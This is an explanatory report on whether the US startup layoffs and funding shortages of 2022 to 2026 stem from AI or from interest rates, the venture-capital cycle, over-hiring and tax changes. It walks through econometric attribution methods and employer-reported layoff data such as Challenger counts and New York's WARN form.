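# Startup layoffs and funding shortages: separating the effect of AI from interest rates and the business cycle

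## What happened from 2020 to 2026, and the explanations on offer

Technology companies in the United States hired fast during the pandemic, began cutting jobs in 2022 and have kept cutting at varying rates since. Over the same years, many startups (young companies that aim to grow quickly, usually with investors' money before they have much revenue) found they could no longer raise as much money as they had expected. Executives, investors and economists blame higher interest rates, the end of a boom in venture capital, pandemic over-hiring, a change in tax law and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and it is hard to determine how much of the loss in jobs and funding would not have happened without a given cause (attribution).

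Most of the careful statistical work on these explanations measures employment and hiring across the whole economy, where startups are a small part. A finding about programmers at large employers may not apply to a forty-person company that is running out of cash.

### How a startup gets its money

Venture capital comes from pension funds, university endowments, insurers and rich families. They commit money to a venture fund, typically for about ten years, and the fund's managers spend the first few years buying shares in startups. The managers usually charge around 2% of the fund a year and keep about a fifth of the profits.

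A startup sells its shares in rounds, starting with a seed round, then a Series A, a Series B and so on, often a year or two apart. Each round sets a price for the company. If investors pay $10 million for a fifth of the shares, they value the whole company at $50 million, including the new money. Founders plan on a higher price in the next round. If investors will pay only a lower one, the founders and earlier backers have to give up a larger share of the company for the same cash, and some companies find no buyer at any price. A funding shortage, which the press calls a "funding drought", is a period when this happens to many startups that would earlier have raised money.

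Investors mostly get cash back at an exit, when another company buys the startup or it lists on the stock market. Most startups return little or nothing, so a few big exits have to make up for the losses on the rest. Exits also affect startups that are far from one, because pension funds and endowments use the proceeds to back the next set of funds. When stock market listings stall, seed-stage founders have more trouble raising money a year or two later.

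Between funding rounds, a startup depends on its runway, the number of months before its cash runs out. A company with $9 million in the bank that spends $900,000 a month and earns $150,000 loses $750,000 a month, so it has twelve months of runway. If it lays off enough people to save $150,000 a month, it has fifteen (ignoring severance pay). Extending the runway is a good reason for a layoff, whether or not anyone's work has become unnecessary.

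### From near-zero rates to coding agents

In March 2020 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut its policy rate to between 0 and 0.25% and left it there for two years. Borrowing was cheap, people were stuck at home, and demand for online services jumped. Technology companies hired more people to meet that demand. US venture investment roughly doubled between 2020 and 2021.

Then inflation rose, and in March 2022 the Fed began to raise rates. By July 2023 the policy rate was 5.25–5.5%, after the fastest increase in four decades. Venture investment fell to about half its peak. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which held the deposits of a large share of American startups, collapsed after heavy losses on bonds that had fallen in value as rates rose. The tracking site Layoffs.fyi counted roughly 165,000 job cuts at technology companies worldwide in 2022 and more than 260,000 in 2023.

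Meta announced 11,000 layoffs in November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so ChatGPT did not cause them. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes what AI models could do in 2022 as very limited. It treats a direct effect on jobs as more plausible from 2024, when both the models and companies' use of them had advanced.

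The cause of the later cuts is harder to identify. The Fed lowered rates by one percentage point in late 2024 and by another three quarters of a point in late 2025, to 3.5–3.75%. Layoffs slowed from their 2023 peak but did not stop. Meanwhile, AI tools for programmers became more capable. Early ones such as GitHub Copilot suggested the next few lines of code, while the coding agents that spread through 2025 and 2026 take a task in plain English, write the program, run it and fix their own mistakes. Companies announcing layoffs have increasingly named AI as a reason, but SIEPR reports that both industry leaders and labor economists are somewhat skeptical of this claim.

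### The economy in late 2026

Cheap money has not come back. In September 2026 the Fed raised its rate for the first time in three years (Rugaber, *Federal Reserve keeps rates unchanged despite elevated inflation*, 2026). In October it held the range at 3.75–4%. The vote was 10 to 2, and both dissenters wanted another increase (Morningstar, *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement*, 2026). In late November, markets expected a quarter-point rise at the 8–9 December meeting (Xinhua, *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October*, 2026).

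Interest rates are rising because of inflation. Consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October, or 3.3% without food and energy, on the measure in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). The Fed's target is 2%. Rugaber lists AI infrastructure construction and energy among the forces pushing prices up. So AI may be part of why rates are rising, which would make it harder to treat AI and interest rates as separate causes.

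Output is growing quickly. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% after inflation in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second, and that faster investment was a main reason for the pickup.

Unemployment was 4.6% in November 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), and 4.0% a year later. Yet employers shed 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes that month's fall in the rate to people leaving the labor market. The workforce had shrunk by a million in a year. One economist Rainey quotes interprets the figures as full employment, with hardly anyone left to hire. Another, Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union, sees an economy stuck in "low hire,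 low fire". If she is right, a laid-off programmer would struggle to find work even though layoffs across the economy are rare, because few employers are hiring.

None of this amounts to a recession. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization, semi-officially dates recessions. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The latest one ran from the peak of February 2020 to the trough of April 2020. The committee waits for months of data before announcing a recession, so it could still date a downturn to late 2026, but growth above 4% makes that seem unlikely. In Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), forecasters most often expected the next recession to start in 2029 or later, and they thought a collapse in AI spending was the most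 likely cause.

The committee's definition excludes a slump confined to one industry. Technology could therefore have a bad downturn in 2022 and 2023 without a national one. People who blame "the business cycle" for startup layoffs generally mean this narrower downturn.

### Explanations that do not need AI

Higher interest rates make safe bonds more attractive relative to ten-year investments in startups, and they reduce what investors will pay today for profits far in the future. They also tighten the budgets of startups' potential customers.

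There has been no national recession since the spring of 2020, so the layoffs and funding shortages since then can't be attributed to one. A recession would have cut sales and hiring nearly everywhere. Venture capital can go from boom to bust without a recession. High valuations and easy exits attract money, investors back too many similar companies, and when the exits disappoint, investors pull back. Central banks can speed up or slow down this cycle, but venture capital had similar booms and busts long before 2020.

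The simplest explanation is over-hiring. Companies thought the 2020–21 surge in online demand would last, hired to meet it, and later cut staff.

The tax explanation is that, from 2022, a provision of the 2017 tax law stopped companies from deducting research costs, including programmers' pay, in full in the year they spent the money. They had to spread the deduction over five years, or fifteen for work done abroad, so a company that was losing cash could still owe tax on a paper profit. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025.

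Offshoring moves a job to a country with lower wages. The job disappears from American payrolls, but someone still does the work. The remote work habits that companies developed during the pandemic made offshoring easier.

### What "because of AI" can mean

People who say that a job was lost "because of AI" may mean any of five things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The most literal explanation is that *AI does the work*, replacing labor task by task. For example, a company with fifty customer service staff might need only twenty once a chatbot resolves most of the questions. This need not cause layoffs, since a company can leave posts empty as people quit. SIEPR reports that human resources executives see AI's influence more in merged roles and in hiring that never takes place than in layoffs.

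Sometimes *managers cut jobs because they expect* AI to do the work. The tool may be half-built or untested. The layoff would not have happened without AI, so AI counts as a cause in the sense of attribution, even if the tool turns out to be useless. If the company guessed wrong, it has to rehire, give the remaining staff more work or let the service get worse.

A company may also *cut jobs to pay for AI*. Chips, data centers and computing are expensive, and wages are among the few large costs that management can reduce quickly. SIEPR lists freeing up cash for AI investment among the apparent motives for recent layoffs. The people laid off could be recruiters or event planners, even though no AI system has taken over their work.

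Another explanation is that competing AI products take a company's customers. For example, students stop paying for a homework-help service when they find that a general chatbot is good enough. The lost revenue threatens jobs across the company, including those of its accountants, whether or not AI could do accounting.

Finally, *investors move money to AI companies*. For example, a startup that sells scheduling software to dentists would have raised its Series B from a venture fund without much trouble in 2021. In 2025 the same fund invests in an AI company instead, and the dental startup runs out of money even though it neither used AI nor competed with it. This version is the most specific to startups, but it is hard to test. AI is responsible for the lost round only if the fund would have backed the dental startup had there been no AI boom. Without the boom, pension funds and endowments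 might instead have committed less to venture capital, and AI's large share of venture investment doesn't show which would have happened.

"AI washing" means blaming AI for job cuts made for other reasons, and it is separate from the five explanations. A company that has run low on cash or hired too many people has an obvious motive to do it, because shareholders respond better to a story about new technology than to an admission of either problem.

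### AI exposure and AI adoption

Researchers who want to test whether AI does people's work can seldom see which workers use AI, or what for. Many of them instead use AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up.

The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023). Human raters and GPT-4 sorted tasks from a US government database, which breaks each occupation into tasks, by whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes with no loss of quality. The first group contained tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up that much, the second contained tasks that would need extra software built around the model, and the third contained tasks for which neither would be enough.

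Their middle measure gives full weight to tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up and half weight to those that need the extra software:

exposure = (share of tasks a chatbot alone could speed up) + 0.5 × (share that need extra software)

Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks: four that a chatbot alone can help with, four that need extra software and two that AI cannot help with. Its score is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. By the paper's estimate, language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks for about 80% of US workers, and at least half for about 19%.

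When a task takes half the time, an employer might keep half the staff, keep everyone and get twice as much done, or cut prices and end up hiring. The score does not predict which of these will happen. It is also a judgment about the technology as of early 2023, before coding agents.

Felten, Raj and Seamans published a different kind of exposure score in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It links applications of AI, such as image recognition, to the human abilities that each occupation requires. SIEPR uses this score to compare unemployment across occupations. Since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. This is evidence against mass displacement, but it would not reveal a smaller effect on, say, new graduates, and it leaves out anyone who has given up looking for work.

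AI adoption, unlike exposure, means that a firm or its workers actually use AI. Two bookkeepers have the same exposure score even if only one of their employers has automated its invoices. Adoption is also hard to measure. SIEPR compares several measures, the lowest of which comes from the Census Bureau's representative survey of businesses and puts adoption at about 20% of firms. In a household survey, over 40% of employed people said they use AI at work. Over 50% of customers of Ramp, an expense-management company whose clients skew toward technology companies, spend money on AI. The highest figure, from a survey of executives, is that over 80% of employees use AI at work. These figures differ partly because the surveys count different things. Large firms adopt AI more often than small ones, so the share of firms using AI is lower than the share of workers whose firms use it.

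Exposure scores can help test whether jobs are lost because AI does the work and, to some extent, whether they are lost because managers expect it to. In both cases, losses should be concentrated in high-scoring occupations. The scores are little help with the dental-software startup, because when it closes, the programmer and the office manager both lose their jobs regardless of their exposure.

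## Why the causes are hard to separate

If employment has fallen furthest in the occupations most exposed to AI, AI may be the reason, but employers in those occupations may also have relied on cheap borrowing or hired far too many people in 2021. To measure how much AI contributed, researchers would need to know what would have happened in the same years without it, which nobody can observe. They instead compare groups of workers, and have to make assumptions about how those groups would have fared without AI.

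### Shares that do not add up to 100%

Most diseases have several causes, and epidemiologists too attribute to each one the cases that would not have happened without it. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) stresses that the comparison is with a population that never had the risk factor, not one that gives it up today. Layoffs likewise need to be compared with those in an economy that never had AI, because cancelling AI subscriptions now would not reverse a company's 2024 decisions not to hire.

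Suppose a firm's staffing depends on AI and interest rates like this:

| | Staff | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither AI nor high rates | 100 | 0 |
| High rates only | 90 | 10 |
| AI only | 95 | 5 |
| Both | 75 | 25 |

The firm actually faces both AI and high interest rates, and has 75 staff. Without AI it would have 90, so removing AI saves 15 jobs. Without high rates it would have 95, so removing high rates saves 20. Those savings add up to 35 jobs, but the firm lost only 25. One newspaper could correctly report that AI caused 60% of the losses, and another that interest rates caused 80%.

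AI alone would have led the firm to cut 5 jobs, and high interest rates alone would have led it to cut 10. It cut the other 10 only because it faced both. If rates had been low, managers might have kept those people and used AI to get more done. Both newspapers count these 10 jobs. Health statistics can double-count in the same way. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) cites estimates in which five risk factors together account for 115.8% of deaths from esophageal cancer.

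The shares can also add up to less than the total losses. If high rates alone would have made investors turn a startup down, and their preference for AI companies alone would have done the same, then removing either one would not have saved the startup. By the definition above, neither is responsible for any of the losses, even though all the startup's jobs were lost.

One way to get shares that add up to the total is to introduce the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and average each cause's effect. If AI comes first, it eliminates 5 jobs and high rates then eliminate 20. If high rates come first, they eliminate 10 jobs and AI then eliminates 15. So AI's average is (5 + 15) / 2 = 10 and the average for rates is (10 + 20) / 2 = 15, which add up to 25. These averages are called Shapley values, a concept from game theory. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's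 Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend the method to economists because removing causes in a single order gives answers that depend on the order.

The averaging splits the 10 shared jobs equally by convention, not because of evidence about the firm. If the Federal Reserve wants to know how many jobs low rates would have saved in a world with AI, the answer is still 20. The method also needs a staffing figure for every combination of causes. *Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026) splits the growth of services into six components, which takes 64 calculations for each economy. For layoffs, a researcher can observe the 75 and perhaps, at an earlier date, something close to the 100, but has to estimate the 90 and the 95 from a model or from comparisons with other firms.

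Causes may also affect each other. Ferguson and colleagues give the example of diet, which affects stroke risk partly through blood pressure, so improving diets also removes some of the harm from high blood pressure. Likewise, if AI construction is helping to push up interest rates, some of the job losses caused by high rates are also due to AI.

### When exposed jobs are also sensitive to interest rates

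Now suppose a researcher compares employment growth across occupations and leaves interest rates out. Some occupations lose more jobs than others when rates rise (their interest-rate sensitivity is higher). If these are also the occupations that AI could do, the researcher will blame AI for some of the damage from rates. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and its size follows from a short formula:

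apparent AI effect = true AI effect + (effect of rate sensitivity × change in sensitivity per unit of exposure)

Say that going from no AI exposure to full exposure truly lowers employment growth by 5 percentage points. Each unit of rate sensitivity lowers growth by another 20 points, and sensitivity rises by 0.4 for each unit of exposure. The researcher then finds

−5 + (−20 × 0.4) = −13

and blames AI for 13 points when it is responsible for 5. As the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains, the bias is the product of two coefficients. It disappears if rates have no effect on employment, or if exposed jobs are no more and no less sensitive to them than other jobs.

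If exposed jobs are *less* sensitive to rates, the bias changes sign. If sensitivity falls by 0.4 per unit of exposure, the calculation becomes −5 + 8 = +3, and AI appears to have created jobs. Researchers disagree about which way the relationship runs. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, argue that more exposed jobs are more sensitive to rates, since about 38% of the most exposed fifth of workers are in information, finance and professional services, compared with under 2% of the least exposed fifth. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find that more exposed occupations are less rate-sensitive on average. Construction workers, for instance, are very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI.

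An average for an occupation may be a poor guide to startups. Higher interest rates probably threaten a programmer's job much more at a startup that must raise money within the year than at an insurance company.

The usual remedy is to control for rate sensitivity, but this works only as well as the measure of sensitivity. If an imperfect measure removes half of the 8-point bias in the first example, the apparent effect of AI is still −9. Controlling for rates also does not account for over-hiring, taxes or remote work.

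### Difference-in-differences

Most of the research compares changes in employment, because exposed and less exposed occupations differed long before AI. The basic calculation, difference-in-differences, is

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (less exposed after − less exposed before)

Researchers usually estimate it with a regression:

Yᵢₜ = τ (Eᵢ × Postₜ) + γᵢ + λₜ + ηᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is employment in occupation *i* in month *t*, Eᵢ is the occupation's exposure, and Postₜ is 1 after AI arrives and 0 before. γᵢ removes permanent differences between occupations, λₜ removes changes that affect all of them equally in a given month, and ηᵢₜ is the remaining noise. The researcher wants to estimate τ. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) describes this kind of model as common in research on AI and jobs. It applies the model to individual workers and treats 2023 and 2024 as the years after AI's arrival.

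τ measures the effect of AI only if employment in exposed and less exposed occupations would have changed by the same amount without AI. This assumption is called parallel trends. It fails if the 2022 rate increases reduced employment more in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, because τ would then include part of the effect of the rate increases.

ChatGPT became available everywhere on the same day, so researchers can't compare places that got it early with places that got it late. They can instead compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, which *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* (Abadie, Angrist and colleagues, 2025) calls an exposure design. In an early example, the economist David Card studied the 1990 increase in the US federal minimum wage, which also applied everywhere at once, by comparing low-wage states, where it mattered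 more, with higher-wage states. But anything else that affected exposed occupations around the time of ChatGPT's release can be mistaken for an effect of AI.

Abadie and colleagues also warn that trends generally cannot be parallel in both percentages and numbers of jobs. If 100 exposed jobs and 200 other jobs both grow by 10%, the exposed group gains 10 jobs and the other group gains 20. A researcher would therefore find a gap in the number of jobs added, even though the growth rates are the same.

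### Adding a comparison between ages

A triple difference does the same calculation for two groups of workers, usually young and older ones, and subtracts one result from the other:

triple difference = (young exposed − young other) − (older exposed − older other)

where each term is a change over time. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, calculate it from government records of private employment in 21 states. They compare the last quarter of 2025 with the year to September 2022, and count the fifth of industries whose staff are most exposed to AI as exposed. Their figures are in log points, which are close to percentages when changes are small:

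| Change in employment | Exposed industries | Other industries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24 | −14.3 | +8.2 | −22.5 |
| Ages 35–44 | +2.3 | +6.9 | −4.7 |
| Young minus older | | | −17.8 |

(The −4.7 differs slightly from the figures beside it because of rounding.) A simple difference-in-differences for young workers gives −22.5. Older workers also did a little worse in exposed industries than in others, and subtracting that gap gives a triple difference of −17.8.

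The extra comparison removes anything that shrinks exposed industries by the same proportion at every age, such as a bank cutting all its departments equally when rates rise. It also removes anything that hurts young workers in every industry. Trends no longer have to be parallel, but according to *Conditional Triple Difference-in-Differences* (2025), they must depart from parallel by the same amount in both groups. *Matched Triple-Differences* (2026) calls this the "parallel gaps" assumption.

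High interest rates could easily bias the triple difference. When an employer stops hiring, its youngest age group shrinks first, because no new hires replace the workers who age out of it. If the employers sensitive to interest rates are also the ones exposed to AI, a hiring freeze there makes the triple difference negative even if AI has no effect. Meng and Chen find gaps of similar size after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09.

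Another weakness of comparing young and older workers in the exposed group is that they may do different jobs. If the young ones are mostly programmers and the older ones mostly accountants, a slump in programming looks like a problem of age.

AI may also affect the older workers in the comparison group, which *Three's a crowd* (2026) studies in general form. If AI cuts employment of the young by 6% and raises demand for experienced staff by 4%, the triple difference is about −10. Meng and Chen's results from the monthly household survey show how misleading the triple difference can be. Between 2022 and the period from July 2025 to September 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was almost unchanged (+0.2) in exposed occupations and rose by 7.9 in others. Older workers' employment rose by 8.6 in exposed occupations and by 3.6 in others. The triple difference is therefore −12.7, even though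 the number of young people in exposed jobs did not fall.

*Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) shows that subtracting one adjusted difference-in-differences estimate from another generally gives a biased answer when the parallel-trends assumption holds only after adjusting for characteristics such as workers' education.

### Following the gap month by month

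An event study replaces the single before-and-after comparison with a separate estimate for every month:

Yᵢₜ = Σⱼ τⱼ (Eᵢ × Mⱼₜ) + γᵢ + λₜ + ηᵢₜ

Mⱼₜ is 1 if month *t* is *j* months after the event and 0 otherwise, with *j* negative for months before the event. The researcher leaves out the month just before the event, so each τⱼ measures how much the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs differs from its size in that month.

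An average effect over several years can hide how the effect changed during that time. Abadie and colleagues study American laws that let one spouse divorce without the other's consent. On average, the laws seem to have had no clear effect on divorce, but the event study suggests that divorces rose by about 0.3 per thousand people a year for seven years, and later fell to about 0.4 below where they would otherwise have been. An average of AI's effect over 2023–2026 could mislead in the same way, because it combines years when AI could do little of a programmer's work with years when it could do much of it.

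The estimates for the months before ChatGPT's release help check whether trends were parallel. If exposed jobs were already falling behind in the summer of 2022, ChatGPT cannot have caused that part of the decline. Early estimates close to zero give researchers more reason to trust the later ones, but do not prove them right. Abadie and colleagues think the test is worth doing despite its errors. In their simulation, which was set up so that the test would catch diverging trends half the time, it also wrongly flagged about 15% of the cases where trends were parallel.

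Such tests cannot detect a rival cause that starts at the same time as AI, and they can also miss one that takes effect slowly. Suppose employers stop advertising jobs in the spring of 2022 because interest rates are rising. Staff numbers fall only as people leave, so payrolls may not visibly decline until winter, just after ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that this happened.

An early decline could also reflect anticipation, when people respond to a change before it arrives. *Making Event Study Plots Honest* (2025) explains that the early estimates test parallel trends and the absence of anticipation together, so a failure could come from either. Few employers could have been preparing for ChatGPT in the spring of 2022, but by 2025 a manager might well have frozen hiring six months before installing an AI system. A researcher who dates the event to the installation would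 see a pre-trend and might wrongly conclude that the freeze had nothing to do with AI.

Investors and lenders also react when they expect the Fed to raise interest rates, often well before it does. Researchers who study the effects of rates therefore often use monetary policy shocks, the parts of rate changes that markets did not expect.

The choice of baseline year also matters, because if exposed employers overhired in 2021 and 2022, a return to normal staffing looks like a loss when measured from 2022. Using 2019 as the baseline instead, Meng and Chen find a household-survey gap of −11.9, close to their original −12.7, but the 2019-based estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

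### Comparing workers inside the same firm

With records that link workers to employers, researchers can go further and replace the monthly term λₜ with firm-time effects, a separate term μₖₜ for every firm *k* in every month:

Yₖᵢₜ = Σⱼ τⱼ (Eᵢ × Mⱼₜ) + γₖᵢ + μₖₜ + ηₖᵢₜ

Controls for each firm in each month limit the comparison to workers more and less exposed to AI at the same firm in the same month. Suppose a startup with 20 programmers, the more exposed group, and 10 lab technicians fails to raise its next round and lets 6 programmers and 3 technicians go. Both groups shrink by 30%, so the firm adds nothing to the estimated effect of AI. The controls remove the effects of lost funding, falling sales and a general correction of over-hiring, as long as the firm cuts both groups by the same percentage.

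Startups often don't spread layoffs evenly across occupations. If a startup lets 12 programmers and 3 technicians go, and the layoff rate is 30 points higher for programmers, coding agents could explain the gap. So could the 2022 tax change, which raised the cost of employing programmers, or a decision to stop developing new products until money is easier to raise. Firm-time effects do not separate these explanations, because they only control for shocks that affect all of a startup's occupations equally.

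Firm-time effects also remove some of the job losses that AI causes. When a rival AI product takes a company's customers, or investors abandon a startup for an AI company, everyone's job is at risk, and the controls remove that shared effect from the estimate. If the company closes, it has no workers left to compare. The design can therefore test whether AI replaces particular kinds of workers, but it is nearly useless for finding out whether the AI boom has left other startups short of money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that, with firm-time effects, the decline in employment among young workers in exposed occupations becomes notable only in 2024.

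### A gap between groups is not a total

Suppose 100 people work in jobs exposed to AI and 100 work in other jobs. AI takes over the work of five people in the exposed group, and all five find jobs in the other group. Employment is now 95 and 105, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of −10 percentage points, even though total employment hasn't changed. This estimate counts each move twice, once as a loss for the exposed group and once as a gain for the comparison group.

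The comparison can just as easily miss a real effect. If AI or a rise in interest rates lowers employment by 3% in every occupation, the monthly term λₜ absorbs the whole loss and no gap appears between the groups. A larger sample of workers or better controls does not help, because the calculation subtracts whatever the groups have in common. Estimating the economy-wide effect requires other information, such as a model of how workers and spending move between occupations.

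In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025, revised 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report the best-known gap of this kind. They find that employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. They call this a descriptive fact, not an estimate of what AI caused.

### What each cause predicts

Since no single comparison isolates AI, researchers also check whether the details of the decline fit one cause better than another.

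| Cause | When jobs decline | Which ages | Which occupations | Hiring or layoffs | If interest rates fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the work | Mostly from 2024, growing as tools improve | Mainly the young, if AI replaces junior tasks | Highly exposed ones, especially where AI automates tasks | Less hiring first, since firms can leave posts empty | Decline continues |
| Managers expect AI to do the work | After late 2022, sometimes before the tools work | No clear pattern | Those managers think AI can do | Either, with rehiring if the tools disappoint | Little change |
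| AI takes customers or investors' money | From 2023 | All | All, at the affected companies | Layoffs and closures | Some relief for funding, little for lost customers |
| Higher interest rates | From spring 2022, with delays | Mainly the young, when hiring stops | Rate-sensitive ones, exposed or not | Less hiring first, then layoffs where cash runs short | Recovery after a delay |
| End of the venture boom | From 2022, later at startups with long runways | All | All, at startups that need money | Layoffs and closures | Partial recovery, depending on exits |
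| Over-hiring | From 2022, until staffing is back to normal | Often recent hires | Those that grew most in 2020–21 | Layoffs, then a hiring freeze | No direct effect |
| Tax change | From 2022, easing after the 2025 law | All | Research staff and programmers | Either | No direct effect |
| Offshoring | Gradually after 2020 | No clear pattern | Those people can do remotely | Either, with hiring abroad | Little change |

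Timing is the best evidence that ChatGPT did not cause the layoffs and funding shortages that began before its release. It is much less useful for separating the effects of interest rates, the end of the venture boom, taxes and over-hiring, because these all became problems in 2022. By 2024, high rates and useful AI tools were both present, which makes their effects harder to separate by date.

Either AI or high interest rates could explain a decline in employment among young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) gives more weight to the finding that losses fall both on young workers and on occupations where people use AI more to automate tasks than to assist with them. Interest rates alone would not naturally produce that combination. Meng and Chen find a difference in the same direction in the household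 survey, but their estimate is imprecise and depends on how they treat earlier trends.

Whether a decline appears to come from less hiring or more separations (all departures, including layoffs and quits) depends on which workers are counted. In Meng and Chen's 21 states, hiring and separations together contribute −23.7 log points to the gap between young and older workers. When every hire and departure is counted, hiring accounts for 4.6 points and separations for 19.1. When people who start and leave within the same quarter are excluded, hiring accounts for 14.8 and separations for 8.9. Both counts are correct, so a study that reports a decline "through hiring" has to explain which hires it includes. Even a clear fall in hiring is consistent with both high interest rates and AI.

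Falling rates should in principle provide the clearest test, because they should help rate-sensitive employers but do little for workers whom AI has replaced. The Fed's cuts in 2024 and 2025 were a partial test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap for young exposed workers widened from 15% to 19% over the year to June 2026, which is hard to explain by interest rates alone. But even after the cuts, rates were far higher than during the hiring boom, and employers may take a year or more to respond. Rates have since begun to rise again, so nobody has yet seen how these employers would hire with today's AI tools and 2021's interest rates.

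## What employers say, and what individual cases show

The managers who order a layoff presumably know why, so asking them is an alternative to comparing groups of workers. Employers give their reasons in press releases, on government forms, to shareholders and in surveys, and their answers vary a great deal with the audience.

### How Challenger counts stated reasons

The most widely quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that employers pay to help laid-off staff find new work. Every month it adds up the job cuts US employers announce. CME Group (2026) describes the count as built on mass-layoff data from state labor departments. According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), Challenger takes each employer's reason from a press release, securities filing or other public announcement, and sorts the cuts under headings such as restructuring, closing, or market and economic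 conditions. It added a heading for AI in 2023. Challenger does not check whether the stated reasons are true.

Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, up from 43,994 in October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They cited AI for 20,992 of the November cuts (28%) and market and economic conditions for 25,107 (33%), according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). From January to November, they cited AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of the total.

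AI's share of announced cuts was under 5% in the same months of 2025. The share rose partly because the total fell. Employers announced 41% fewer cuts than in the first eleven months of 2025, when the Trump administration was shrinking the federal workforce, and the decline in government cuts accounts for more than half of that drop. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the 142,393 cuts attributed to AI would have made up 12% of it.

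The monthly figures for AI are erratic:

| Month | Announced cuts citing AI |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 31,039 |
| November 2025 | 6,280 |
| December 2025 | 142 |
| May 2026 | 38,579 |
| October 2026 | 1,265 |
| November 2026 | 20,992 |

The October 2025 figure comes from The Washington Times (2025) and the next one from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). The December figure is the full-year total in the firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) minus the earlier months. It is hard to believe that AI took over the work of 31,000 people in October 2025 but only 142 in December.

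The monthly count varies widely because it rests on a few hundred announcements, some of them very large. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) records nearly 450 separate plans in a month with 153,074 cuts, or about 340 jobs per plan. In November 2026 Procter & Gamble announced that 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs would go by the end of the decade, partly because of AI, according to Human Resources Director. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, compared with 2,304 a year earlier. Employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790, compared with 1,380. Procter & Gamble's plan therefore probably explains most of the consumer products figure and much of the sixteenfold jump in AI cuts since October. If the company carries out the plan, the jobs will disappear over about four years.

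The totals by reason assign each lost job a single cause, even if it had several. Procter & Gamble gave several reasons for its cuts, but someone still had to choose one to list them under. In the earlier example, a firm cut ten jobs only because it faced both AI and high interest rates. The totals would list all ten under one or the other.

Challenger can also miss cuts that AI did cause. If a company reorganizes around AI and calls it restructuring, Challenger counts the cuts under restructuring, which was the leading reason in November 2025. It does not count jobs that employers leave unfilled, and a startup that lets eight people go will rarely announce it. The BLS, which surveys employers of all sizes, typically finds more than 1.5 million layoffs and discharges a month, about twenty times Challenger's November total.

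### An empty box on New York's layoff form

Since March 2025, the form employers use to report mass layoffs to New York State has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation". Employers who tick it then specify whether the reason is AI or another technology, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose When Layoffs Are* (2025).

GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reports that none of the more than 750 layoff notices New York received in almost a year named AI. The notices came from 162 employers and covered nearly 28,300 workers. Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley filed notices without ticking the AI box, although all three have talked about adopting AI tools (HR Grapevine, *WARN filings*, 2026). In December 2026, Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your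 job* still gave the first-year result and mentioned no later notice that named AI.

Employers cited AI for 4.5% of the cuts that Challenger counted in 2025. If each of New York's 162 employers had a 4.5% chance of ticking the box, we would expect about seven to tick it, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.955¹⁶², or less than one in a thousand. But the AI cuts in Challenger's count come largely from a few huge employers, so the share of *employers* who blame AI may be much smaller. If it is 1%, the chance of seeing none is about 20%. The fact that no New York employer ticked the box therefore rules out a widespread willingness to report AI as a cause, but not an occasional one.

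The form may also be easy to avoid. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) notes that the state changed the form but not the law behind it. Employers may wonder whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, and whether AI has to be the only reason for a layoff or just one of them. Other lawyers read the rule more strictly. Gutstein and Uddin (2025) call the checkbox mandatory in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*.

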